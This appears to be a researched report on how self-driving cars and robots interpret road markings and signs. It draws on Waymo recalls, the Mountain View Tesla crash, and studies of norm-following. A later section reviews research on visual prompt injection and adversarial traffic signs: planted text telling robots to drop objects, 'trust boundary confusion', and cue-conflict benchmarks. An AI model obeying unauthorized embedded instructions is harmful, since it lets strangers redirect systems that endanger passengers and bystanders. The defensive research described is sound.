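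In layouts they had already seen, Claude Opus 5 completed the task without a violation in 55.3% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. The human score was 88%, but it counts only the best performance among the about four people who tried each norm. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so it could evidently follow the norms but had trouble finding out what they were.

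The models sometimes changed their behavior after getting a red X themselves, but they learned little from red Xs given to other agents. A robot that learned this way would have to offend people before it picked up a local custom. It would also get much less feedback outside the simulation, because many people who are annoyed by a robot will walk around it.

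## Outdated, conflicting and missing markings

The models in NormAct always receive a current picture of their surroundings, but markings in real places can be outdated or missing. Paint wears off, road crews close a lane without removing its lines, and a power cut turns off the traffic lights. These conditions can lead a self-driving car to behave wrongly, even though nobody meant to mislead it. The next section covers signs that are false on purpose.

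These accidental failures are of four kinds:

- A marking is wrong or worn, so it no longer shows what the road authority intended.
- A marking is outdated, like the lines of a lane that a crew has closed for the night.
- Two signals conflict, as when an officer holds traffic back under a green light.
- An expected signal is absent, as at a junction where the lights have lost power.

When a self-driving car does the wrong thing, either the road was misleading or the car misread a road that was marked well enough. One way to tell is to ask whether an attentive human driver new to the road would have made the same mistake. The test is rough because people and cars have different senses, but road engineers design for human drivers.

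### A worn line in Mountain View

On March 23, 2018, Walter Huang was driving a Tesla Model X on US Route 101 in Mountain View, California. He was using Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead but requires the driver to watch the road. At a left exit, the road splits around a gore area, a wedge of pavement that widens from a point and ends at a concrete barrier. Drivers are not supposed to enter it, but it has a line on each side, like a lane.

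The line between Huang's lane and the gore area was worn. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found that Autopilot steered the car left into the gore area without alerting Huang. The Tesla no longer had a car ahead of it, so it sped up from 62 to about 71 mph and hit the end of the barrier, killing him.

The NTSB blamed the steering on the limitations of Autopilot's vision software. It also blamed the crash on Huang's failure to react, which it attributed to overreliance on Autopilot and probably to distraction by a game on his phone. It criticized Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers' attention. The crash cushion in front of the barrier could not absorb the impact properly because another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and nobody had repaired it.

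By the test above, the place was adequate and the car misread it, since other drivers routinely passed the same worn line without following the gore area into the barrier. A person can see the barrier and the exit signs, and knows that a lane doesn't normally start at a point and end at a barrier. A system that recognizes a lane mainly by the lines on either side may mistake the gore area for a lane. Huang had told his family that Autopilot had steered toward this barrier before, so the system seems to have misread this location repeatedly.

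That doesn't absolve the road authority. A freshly painted lane line would have made the error less likely, and a working crash cushion might have saved Huang's life. A camera that depends on lane markings may need them maintained to a higher standard than attentive drivers do.

### Closed lanes with intact lines

When a freeway lane is closed, its lines are outdated until it reopens, even if they are in perfect condition. Cones, signs and flashing lights override the lines, but Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly failed to act on them in 2026.

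Waymo issued a recall in June after its cars entered closed construction zones 13 times. A recall of a self-driving car usually means a software update rather than a trip to a garage. Waymo described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The stated cause is therefore the company's own account.

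Six of the entries were in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. The cars did not recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area, all on May 18, when cars drove between the cones that closed off the neighboring lane. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) also mentions flashing lights. A passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that his car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge.

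According to the filing, the cars entered the zones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognize the construction zone, or both. With the first fault, a car recognizes the closure but gives it too little weight when avoiding something else, while with the second it lacks information a human driver would have, that the row of cones marks a closure.

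To illustrate the second fault, suppose the planner's penalty is 50 points for entering a closed lane and 80 for staying near a vehicle it classifies as a hazard. It will always enter the closed lane to get away from such a vehicle. Raising the closed-lane penalty to 200 fixes this, but the penalty can't be infinite, because the car should be able to enter an empty closed lane to avoid being hit by a truck. RAD, the planner that did best on interPlan, also relaxes its rules when something blocks its lane. A planner needs some flexibility of this kind, but it is hard to decide which hazards justify it.

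The first fault is harder to excuse, because the evidence for a closure was so strong. Suppose that only one stretch of freeway lane in a thousand is closed. A car's software detects a row of cones at 95% of closures, and wrongly detects one on 0.1% of open stretches. After one detection, the probability that the lane is closed is

0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.49.

Closures are so rare that a single fairly reliable cue raises the probability of one to only 0.49. If the car also detects a closure sign, which it does at 90% of closures and by mistake on 0.1% of open stretches, the probability rises to about 0.999, provided mistakes about the two cues are independent. But a probability of 0.49 should already be enough to make a car slow down and leave the lane, because people may be working in it. A person who didn't know the road would need only the cones. In all 13 entries,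 then, the place seems to have given adequate guidance.

Speed makes the task harder for a machine that reasons slowly. Miki and colleagues' walking robot queried its vision-language model every ten seconds, and a car at 65 mph covers about 290 meters in that time.

To remedy the problem, Waymo updated its software to recognize construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and make remote staff better able to help. (A later section covers data feeds that can alert a car to road works.) All the driverless cars had the new software by June 29, four days after Waymo began to return to freeways.

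### October and November 2026

The entries resumed in the fall. The November recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones.

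| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars enter construction zones in Phoenix |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| June 16–29 | Waymo installs the June recall software |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software again |
| November 9 | Three cars enter coned-off lanes |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
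| November 19 | Waymo files two recalls |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the DMV acted because three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280.

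The dates of the Burlingame entries are uncertain. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates them to November 5, which would make them part of the eight. They could instead be the three entries of November 9, which the recall filing records as happening after the update.

Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, its second halt to freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's restriction stays in force until the company corrects the problems. Waymo had no permanent remedy when it filed the closed-lane recall of November 19, and its interim remedy is to stay off freeways.

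Reports also disagree about how many cars the November recalls cover. The correct number is 4,488, which includes cars with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871, which is the number in the June filing. That filing covered only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

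Three times, Waymo changed something and cars still entered closed lanes afterwards. The company had already restricted freeway driving in April until it could improve the cars' response to closures, and the seven Bay Area entries came a month later. This looks like the problem with Amodei and colleagues' penalty for breaking vases, because a fix for a missed ramp sign in Phoenix may do nothing for cones beside a merging lane near San Francisco. The phrase "reduce exposure" suggests that the November 6 update worked partly by keeping cars away from closures, which doesn't help a car that meets one anyway.

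The counts alone don't prove that the fixes failed, though. Waymo was expanding, and if its cars passed ten times as many closures in October as in April, eight incidents would be an improvement.

### Which signal comes first

A closed lane is also a simple case of conflict, since the paint and the cones call for different behavior. Drivers learn an order of precedence for such cases:

1. A police officer or other authorized person directing traffic overrides a traffic light.
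2. A working traffic light overrides a stop or yield sign at the same junction.
3. Temporary signs, cones and markings override permanent ones.

This order of precedence makes sense because the instructions that take priority are usually based on more recent information. A police officer can see an approaching fire engine, which the engineer who set the light's timing months ago could not have known about. The stop sign at the light is there for when the light is out of order. A road crew knows about a hole that the people who painted the lane did not know about.

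The newest marking or signal isn't always the right one to follow. A cone that a crew forgot to collect is newer than the paint, but it is also outdated. If a passer-by waves a car through a red light, the car has to judge whether that person has any authority (see the next section). An officer's permission also has limits. If she waves a car on while a child is crossing, the driver should still wait.

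The second recall of November 19 covers intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand, and it shows that a car can give the right instruction priority and still fail to keep following it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, and then something briefly hid the officer from view. According to a Chinese news report that summarizes NHTSA's notice, 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), the cars might stop for the hand signal but then not stay stopped. The defect affected software older than the September 17 update, and Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6.

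A stop sign and the rule it expresses are still there after a truck has driven past. An officer's raised hand is visible only for a moment, but the command stays in force until she gives another one or leaves, so the car has to remember it. Miki and colleagues' walking robot needed information from earlier images for the same reason.

How long should the car remember? Let p be the probability that the officer is still holding traffic. Suppose that driving into the junction does 1,000 units of harm if she is, and that waiting a few more seconds costs 5. The car should wait as long as

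p × 1,000 > 5,

which means until p falls below 0.5%. A passing truck hardly changes p. If the car can see the whole junction and nobody is directing traffic, p falls quickly, and it should move off instead of waiting all afternoon for an officer who has gone home. A car that considers only its latest camera image has in effect set p to zero as soon as the truck is in the way.

In this case the place was adequate until something hid the officer. A person would have remembered her.

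Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, draws a broader conclusion from these incidents: "Driving is not just about rules and infrastructure. It's a social behavior." His best example is from Highway 280. The California Highway Patrol sometimes clears a stretch of freeway by having a car with flashing lights zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody passes. The Waymo tried to pass the patrol car, and Rivers adds that it briefly used the shoulder.

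Hogan had never heard of this maneuver when he first saw it after moving to California. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car, because an officer swerving with the lights on probably doesn't want other cars close by. So a stranger could work out the right behavior from general knowledge about police, without knowing the local practice. The lane lines and posted speed limit would not have helped. By the test of the attentive stranger, the Waymo misread the situation, though a few human strangers might have done so too.

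### When the conflict is inside the car

The school-bus recall of December 2025 involved a road on which the signals agreed. In the United States, a school bus that is letting children on or off flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and drivers have to stop and stay stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars went wrong in the following way:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the bus.
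2. While waiting, it concluded that it might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. It has a rule against holding up such vehicles, so it drove on to clear the way.
4. The bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Each rule is sensible on its own, and Waymo's cars had followed the one about priority vehicles before without this result. A software release on August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. The cars then began to misclassify a bus stopped for children as a vehicle they were obstructing. The signals on the bus had not changed. In the first known event, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus.

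The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the behavior. By November 17, it had installed software that prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way.

According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began examining on November 6, 2026, whether the remedy had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. The query covers 2,895 cars. The 2025 fix would not necessarily prevent incidents with a different cause. In the case that first led NHTSA to investigate, a Waymo approached from a side street on the right of the bus and passed in front of it. The stop arm may have been hard to see from there, since US school buses carry it on the left, but the bus was also using its flashing lights and a second arm at the front.

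A school bus with two stop arms out and red lights flashing is about as clear as a traffic signal can be. The car either misread the signal or read it correctly and didn't follow it.

### A gate that a car should break

On November 17, 2026, a driverless Waymo got stuck on trolley tracks at a crossing in downtown San Diego. The gates were down, the warning lights were flashing and a train was approaching. According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, which relies on press reports, the car reversed through the lowered gate to clear the tracks, damaging the gate. There was no report that the train hit the car.

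Smashing through the gate was probably the best thing the robotaxi could do by then, although it looks bad on video. A lowered gate is meant to keep vehicles off the tracks. A car already on them serves that purpose by driving out through the gate, which is what rail-safety campaigners tell trapped drivers to do. A car with an absolute rule against hitting gates would have stayed on the tracks.

As with the park sign and Fuller's army truck, the driver has to know what the gate is for, because its position doesn't determine what a car on the wrong side of it should do. The order of precedence above doesn't help either, since the gate and the warning lights are both current, valid and properly placed.

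The mistake came earlier, when the car stopped on the tracks. Drivers are supposed to wait before a crossing until there is room for them on the far side. It is unclear why the Waymo didn't wait, or whether something about the crossing misled it. Human drivers also get trapped this way, usually because they follow a line of traffic that then stops.

### Dark traffic lights

A missing signal is easy to overlook because there may be nothing to see. A driver notices that a traffic light is out only by recognizing the unlit signal or by expecting one there. A self-driving car's map can record where to expect signals, which makes it a more dependable guide to them at night than the eyes of a driver new to the area.

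On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo robotaxis stopped at intersections and in the road, some long enough to add to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service.

In California, drivers have to treat a junction with dead traffic lights as an all-way stop, and Waymo said afterwards that its software did so. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that the answers came late.

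Suppose 20 operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, with 10 requests a minute, nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the number to 100 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes at its junction.

With the traffic lights out, drivers had to remember the rule for a dark junction. Waymo's cars could also apply that rule, but when they were unsure they had to queue for advice. This procedure worked for single broken lights but failed when the lights were out across a whole district. A human driver who is unsure can settle the matter with other drivers by eye contact or a wave. Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

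Flooded roads are a worse case because often no signal was ever there. A recall that NHTSA acknowledged in May 2026 covered 3,791 Waymo cars that might slow down for standing water but then drive into it. The lane lines lead straight into the water, and its surface gives little indication of its depth. Such a road can mislead an attentive stranger too, and human drivers enter floodwater often enough that US weather forecasters run a campaign telling them to turn around. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed the cars' maps and restricted their operation in bad weather, rather than relying on the cars to judge the water.

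### What crash rates can answer

Waymo answers its critics by saying that its cars crash less than people do. When it filed the November recalls, it said its technology outperforms comparable human drivers and greatly reduces crashes with injuries, as Claims Journal reports. The latest company figure, from September 2026, is 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads, according to Rivers.

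If the comparison is fair, it is strong evidence that the cars as a whole do not make the roads they use more dangerous. Somebody choosing between a robotaxi and a tired human driver would care most about this overall risk. Errors at closures and school buses have not come close to offsetting the crashes avoided by having no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone.

The crash rate hardly measures whether the cars can read a place whose markings are outdated or in conflict. The 11 closed-lane entries of October and November caused no collisions, so they don't affect the rate. The 12 school-bus citations don't affect it either.

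The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. If each entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, eleven entries in a row would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). So the record doesn't rule out a risk that high, though the true figure is probably much lower. Road workers may also have prevented some collisions by getting out of the way, just as people on pavements make room for delivery robots.

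An average over all miles also hides errors in rare situations, as the earlier calculation with Waymo's driving logs showed. Mistakes come in clusters, too. On May 18, seven cars running the same software drove into closed lanes in one area. Seven human drivers are unlikely to misread the same cones independently.

A more relevant comparison would be with how often human drivers make the same errors. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, and people may well do it more often than Waymo's cars. For closed lanes, the comparison would also require knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. Eleven entries out of 100,000 closures would be about 0.01%, a rate few human drivers could object to. Out of 1,000 closures, it would be 1.1%, and a road crew passed by a hundred robotaxis every night could expect about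 one a night to drive into the area where they were working.

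## False signs and the question of who may instruct a robot

A self-driving car must respond to some text and symbols, or it would drive past a flagger holding up a sign to stop traffic at roadworks. But if it obeyed all of them, anyone could direct it with a handwritten sign. Reading the sign correctly isn't enough, because the word "STOP" looks the same whether the person holding it is a road worker or someone with no authority to stop traffic.

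An order of precedence, such as cones over painted lines, ranks genuine signals. A robot also has to decide whether a signal is valid.

### Instructions and information

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer of an app, then those from the user. Text in an image has "No Authority", and the model should ignore any instructions in it unless a higher-ranking source has delegated authority to that text. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires an AI agent to authenticate the source of an instruction instead of inferring it from the content. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) warns that the work of robots in homes and public spaces could gradually shift toward purposes nobody authorized if the robots took directions from people they were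 not assigned to follow.

A flagger can't log in to a passing car, and the passenger hasn't told the car to obey her. The car's designers can delegate authority in advance by programming it to obey road signs and road workers, but the car still has to determine which signs are real and who is a road worker.

The strict answer limits a robot less than it seems to, because the robot can treat a sign as information without treating it as an instruction. If a "wet paint" note is true, the robot's owner won't want the robot to touch the paint, whoever wrote the note. But a "staff only" sign binds visitors only if the person who put it up had the right to restrict access. The flagger's sign is both evidence of danger ahead and an instruction that drivers have a duty to obey.

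### Trust boundary confusion

In computer security, a trust boundary separates inputs that a system trusts, such as its owner's commands, from outside data that it doesn't trust. A robot's camera has no such boundary, since binding signs, advertisements and forgeries all arrive as pixels. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "trust boundary confusion". A robot makes a "fail-closed" error if it ignores a sign it should have followed, and a "fail-open" error if it follows one it should have ignored.

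One classification sorts signs by what happens when a robot follows them. A sign is helpful if following it leads to a safe plan, even one that overrides the user. It is misleading if it makes the robot do something unsafe or depart from what the user wants. For example, "TURN RIGHT" is helpful if it directs the robot around a roadblock, but misleading if it directs the robot off a cliff.

Taken literally, these definitions overlap. A "Road Closed" sign keeps the car safe, but it also stops the car from driving ahead as the passenger asked. Presumably the researchers mean what the passenger would want after learning about the closure. The definitions also don't address who has the authority to instruct the car. A stranger's accurate warning counts as helpful, and a genuine "staff only" sign is hard to classify if it has nothing to do with safety.

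Chang and colleagues tested seven models by giving each one a picture, a user's instruction and a list of possible actions, and asking for a plan. The picture contained a line of text that was either helpful, such as a notice that the paint on a table was still wet, or misleading, such as an order to drop whatever the robot was holding. Some tasks involved handling household objects and others involved editing photographs, where the helpful text might be a copyright warning. They counted a model as following the text if its plan was closer to the text's goal than to the user's.

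The table shows how often five of the models followed each kind of text, with and without the researchers' remedy. The scores seem to come from the photograph tasks.

| Model | Misleading text | Helpful text | Misleading, with remedy | Helpful, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
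| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Most of the models could read the text, since they detected it more than 80% of the time when asked to look for it, but several left it out of their plans. GPT-5 scored perfectly on misleading text, but it also ignored nearly all the helpful text, so its score is no evidence of good judgment. Chang and colleagues report that most models followed misleading text more readily than helpful text, especially in the household tasks, but in these scores only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. All of these models are more than a year old.

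The remedy uses three calls to the same model. The first lists all the text and symbols in view. The second compares the list with the user's instruction and decides whether the text is helpful or misleading. The third plans the actions, following either the text or the user. A simpler defense removed any embedded text it found. This stopped GPT-4o from following misleading text, but also from following any helpful text. Gemini needed both the listing and the judging calls. When it only listed the text before planning, it followed misleading text 36% of the time, and when it only judged the text, it followed almost none of the helpful text.

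The remedy works largely because its designers wrote rules for each setting about which kinds of text may override the user. Once the system classifies a sign as helpful, it drops the user's instruction entirely, so a note about wet paint on one table could cancel an errand that the robot could have finished by using another table. Three calls also take longer than one, which matters in a moving car.

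In a demonstration with a real robot arm, a user asked GPT-4o to put a toy rabbit in a box. Without the remedy, the model planned to pick up the toy despite a handwritten warning that the paint was wet. With the remedy, it raised an alert instead. Without the remedy, it also refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) found in *CHAI* that planted signs can change the decisions of drones and driving systems built on such models.

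### When a cue contradicts the robot's instructions

A vision-language-action model may have no separate step for judging a sign. In *LIBERO-VIFO*, Qian, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these models on 40 simulated tasks, such as moving an object to a particular place. They added cues such as text, arrows, hand gestures and signs to the robot's camera images, and varied what the robot was told.

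| Instruction to the robot | What the researchers counted | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary task, with no cue in view | Completed the instructed task | 95.8–98.9% |
| Follow the visual cue | Completed the cue's task | 0–61.2% |
| One task, while the cue showed another | Completed the cue's task | 0% |
| The same conflict | Completed the instructed task | 83.6–95.4% |
| None | Completed the cue's task | 32.2–60.1% |

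Qian and colleagues caution that the zero may partly reflect a weak ability to follow cues rather than a reliable ability to ignore unauthorized ones. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, never completed a cue's task even when told to follow the cue, so its zero under conflict is uninformative. Weak ability can't be the whole explanation, though. Another model, Action-Sketcher, completed 61.2% of the cues' tasks when told to follow the cues and none when given a different instruction, so language clearly took priority for that model.

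The zero also covers only completed tasks. Every model did 1.8 to 13.3 percentage points worse at its instructed task with a conflicting cue in view than with no cue. The cues may have distracted the models or covered part of the image.

The results without an instruction are more worrying, but they probably overstate how well the models follow cues. OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.8% of the tasks indicated by the cues without an instruction, but none when told to follow the cue. It may have learned in training which task goes with which arrangement of objects. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this, and a trial with neither a cue nor an instruction would help measure it. The cues did make some difference, since the model's completion rate without an instruction ranged from 3.3% with arrows and similar symbols to 83.1% with highlighted objects. When the researchers placed text cards, signs and codes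 in the simulated scene as objects instead of overlaying them on the image, completion without an instruction fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points.

A robot waiting for work may be easier to hijack than one that already has a task. Designers can reduce this risk by having the waiting robot stay still until an authorized person instructs it.

Qian and colleagues also told a real robot arm to stack cups while a note in front of it read "STOP". The robot stacked the cups, and the researchers counted this as correct because nobody had authorized the note. Chang and colleagues counted it as a failure when their robot arm did what the user asked and ignored a note about wet paint. If someone had written "STOP" because a cup was cracked, stacking the cups would have been a mistake too.

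### Altered signs and commercial cars

Laboratory results don't always carry over to products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published ways of hiding road signs from recognition software on four commercial car models. Two of the 30 combinations of method, sign and car worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both involved the stop sign and the same car model, and both worked in all three attempts.

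This is good evidence that what fools a research model won't necessarily fool a car on sale. But the researchers tested only attempts to hide real signs. Three of the four car models kept a detected sign in memory until they passed its location, even if it had been in view for only a second and out of view for a minute. This makes real signs harder to hide, but it would make false signs more effective.

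Suppose a car has ten separate chances to register a sign, and an attacker has a 50% chance of fooling it each time. To hide a real sign, the attacker must succeed all ten times, and the probability of that is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The attacker needs only one success to make the car register a false sign, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. The car will then remember the false sign, because it needs memory to keep track of things it can no longer see, such as a police officer hidden by a truck.

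Even flawless recognition software would identify a convincing copy of a stop sign as a stop sign, and it would be correct. The only question would be whether anyone with authority had put the sign there.

### Real cones without authority

In July 2023, the anonymous activist group Safe Street Rebel stopped empty robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. Each car flashed its lights and stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times. Fortune (2023) reports that the "Week of Cone" protest took place while a state regulator was considering whether to let Waymo and Cruise, another robotaxi company, expand. The protesters complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. The regulator later approved the expansion.

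The traffic cones were real, but the people who placed them had no authority to close a road. Road crews don't put cones on cars, so most human drivers would have known this at once and got out to remove the cone. A driverless car can't remove the cone, even if its software detects the prank. Mission Local reports that the companies had to send staff, who could arrive within about ten minutes.

Neither company explained why a cone stopped its cars. The cars may have treated the cone as a sign of a closure, or as an unknown object that made driving unsafe. Ziwen Wan, a researcher quoted by KQED, blamed similar behavior on software that makes cars as cautious as possible. Stopping is defensible when a loose object is on the hood and people may be close by, but this response let anyone with a cone block a street.

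### How people judge a sign, and whether a machine could

People rarely check who put up a sign. They judge it by where it is, what it is made of, whether it fits its surroundings, who would benefit if they obeyed, and how bad a mistake would be.

A machine can check a sign's placement fairly easily. A car can estimate whether a stop sign stands beside its lane or is lying in the back of a truck, and it can compare the sign's location with its map. This should filter out most accidental messages, such as those on billboards and artworks. It works less well against false signs placed where real ones would go, and a map won't show a flagger who arrived that morning.

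Materials work best as evidence that a sign is genuine where the law fixes how a sign must look. Britain's *Road Traffic Act 1988* requires drivers to obey a traffic sign of the prescribed size, color and type that was lawfully placed on or near a road. Courts presume that a sign meets these conditions "unless the contrary is proved". South Australian law makes the presumption of lawful installation conclusive, according to AustLII's *Proof of lawful installation etc of traffic control devices*. Neither law requires a driver to investigate a sign before obeying it, and designers could reasonably build the same presumption into a self-driving car.

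Indoor signs usually have no prescribed design. A robot that trusted only professional-looking signs would ignore a handwritten warning about wet paint and obey a well-printed false sign. Chang and colleagues warn that models may also defer to official-sounding wording, such as "Authorized Personnel Only".

**Fit with the surroundings** is harder to fake because it depends on more than the sign. In one example, a drone looking for a place to land chose a rooftop with people on it because a sign there said "Safe to land". When the system also compared the sign with the people in view, it chose a different roof. A car could similarly check whether a "Road Closed" sign has cones or workers behind it. But people often put up warnings because a danger is hard to see. Wet paint can look dry, and a bridge may be out around the next bend. A lack of supporting evidence should therefore count more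 against a sign that says something is safe than against one that says it is dangerous.

Working out **who benefits** from a sign requires an understanding of what people want. If a billboard tells drivers to turn right, the shop on the right benefits. A language model can probably infer that, but knowing someone's motive doesn't show whether they have the authority to give the instruction. A resident who puts up a homemade "No through traffic" sign wants a quiet street, as the council might, but only the council can close the road. The resident's wishes may still deserve some weight. A delivery robot could take another route as a courtesy if it adds half a minute, but an ambulance should not.

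The **cost of a mistake** is the easiest of these considerations to turn into a rule, provided that someone supplies the costs. Let q be the probability that a sign is genuine. With the costs from the example of the hidden police officer, the dangerous mistake does 1,000 units of harm and the overcautious one costs 5. If a sign forbids something, the robot should obey when

q × 1,000 > (1 − q) × 5,

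which means when q is above about 0.5%. If a sign says that something is safe, the costs change places, and the robot should rely on the sign only when q is above about 99.5%. With the same costs, a scribbled "Keep out" is enough to turn the robot back, but a scribbled "Safe to land" is worth almost nothing.

This suggests letting unverified signs restrict what a robot does but not permit anything new. A self-driving car should stop if a passer-by holds up a hand, but it should not go through a red light because she waves it on, unless it has other evidence of her authority, such as a uniform. Signs must also be unable to change this rule. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends keeping a robot's authority rules separate from untrusted content, so that the text of a notice can't create an exception.

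When q is uncertain, the robot can also look more closely or ask someone. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent in a text-only household simulation whose user sometimes corrected it wrongly. The agent could accept the correction, reject it, inspect the world or ask the user, and it chose the option with the lowest expected loss. When it could inspect everything relevant, it judged every correction properly, but so did an agent that always checked. When the user's answers were perfectly reliable, the expected-loss rule took somewhat less effort than always checking, but a simple cost threshold did equally well. A passing car has less time to inspect a sign and can seldom ask the person who put it up.

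Stopping can be more dangerous than continuing, as when a car obeys a false "STOP" sign on a railway crossing. The calculation also treats each encounter separately, but people learn from earlier ones what works. Once people in a city know that a cone will stop any robotaxi, more of the cones that robotaxis encounter will be pranks, and each one may delay a bus full of people as well as the car.

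## What designers still have to state: maps, written rules and signs for machines

A robot can't learn from a sign whether to trust signs, so its designers have to give it a rule for that. They have to state much else too, but they can't state everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a designer with somebody writing a contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance, and economists and legal scholars have recognized for decades that people can rarely, if ever, write one. The two sides can't imagine every circumstance, working through the ones they can imagine takes time, and a court can't enforce a term about something it can't check. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys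 the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

People sign incomplete contracts anyway, because they expect courts and customs to fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with the box-moving robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose reward doesn't mention the vase in its path. Suppose the employer instead hires a woman and pays her for each box. Her contract doesn't mention the vase either, but she will walk around it, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Her contract therefore has an implied term about vases. Implied terms also protect her, since nobody expects her to finish the job if the employer locks her out.

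Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need to consult the same outside sources of norms. They don't think designers can load a community's norms into a machine, because listing them all would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. Even the rule "don't break the vase" has exceptions. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, people may not care about the vase, unless the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

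### What fills the gaps for a robot

In 2018, robots had almost no way to determine what was customary. Vision-language models now give robots many of the rules that designers leave unstated, although the NormAct results show that these models often fail to apply norms they have learned.

Courts and regulators also fill gaps, but they act on the company rather than the robot. A mover who breaks a vase regrets it the same afternoon, while a robot behaves as before until its company changes the software, as Waymo did after its cars entered closed lanes. However, a software update reaches the whole fleet, whereas every new mover has to learn for herself.

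Contracts also deliberately leave some matters open for the parties or a judge to settle once they know more. A robot's designers do something similar when they have it call a remote operator. This works as long as the robot recognizes that it needs help and not too many robots call at once.

Designers have to state the rest beforehand, in the robot's map, in its rules or in the place itself.

### Maps, limits and live data

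A map can hold facts that nobody can see from the street, such as which buildings have agreed to let a delivery robot in. Designers also use maps to limit where a system may operate. Engineers call the full set of limits, which can include weather and speed, the system's operational design domain.

A limit of this kind doesn't require the robot to recognize anything on the spot. If the map marks the park as off limits, the robot never has to decide whether it counts as a vehicle. But the limit also rules out trips the robot could have managed. Maps also go out of date, and people at the park gate can't see an error in a robot's map the way they can see and report a fallen sign.

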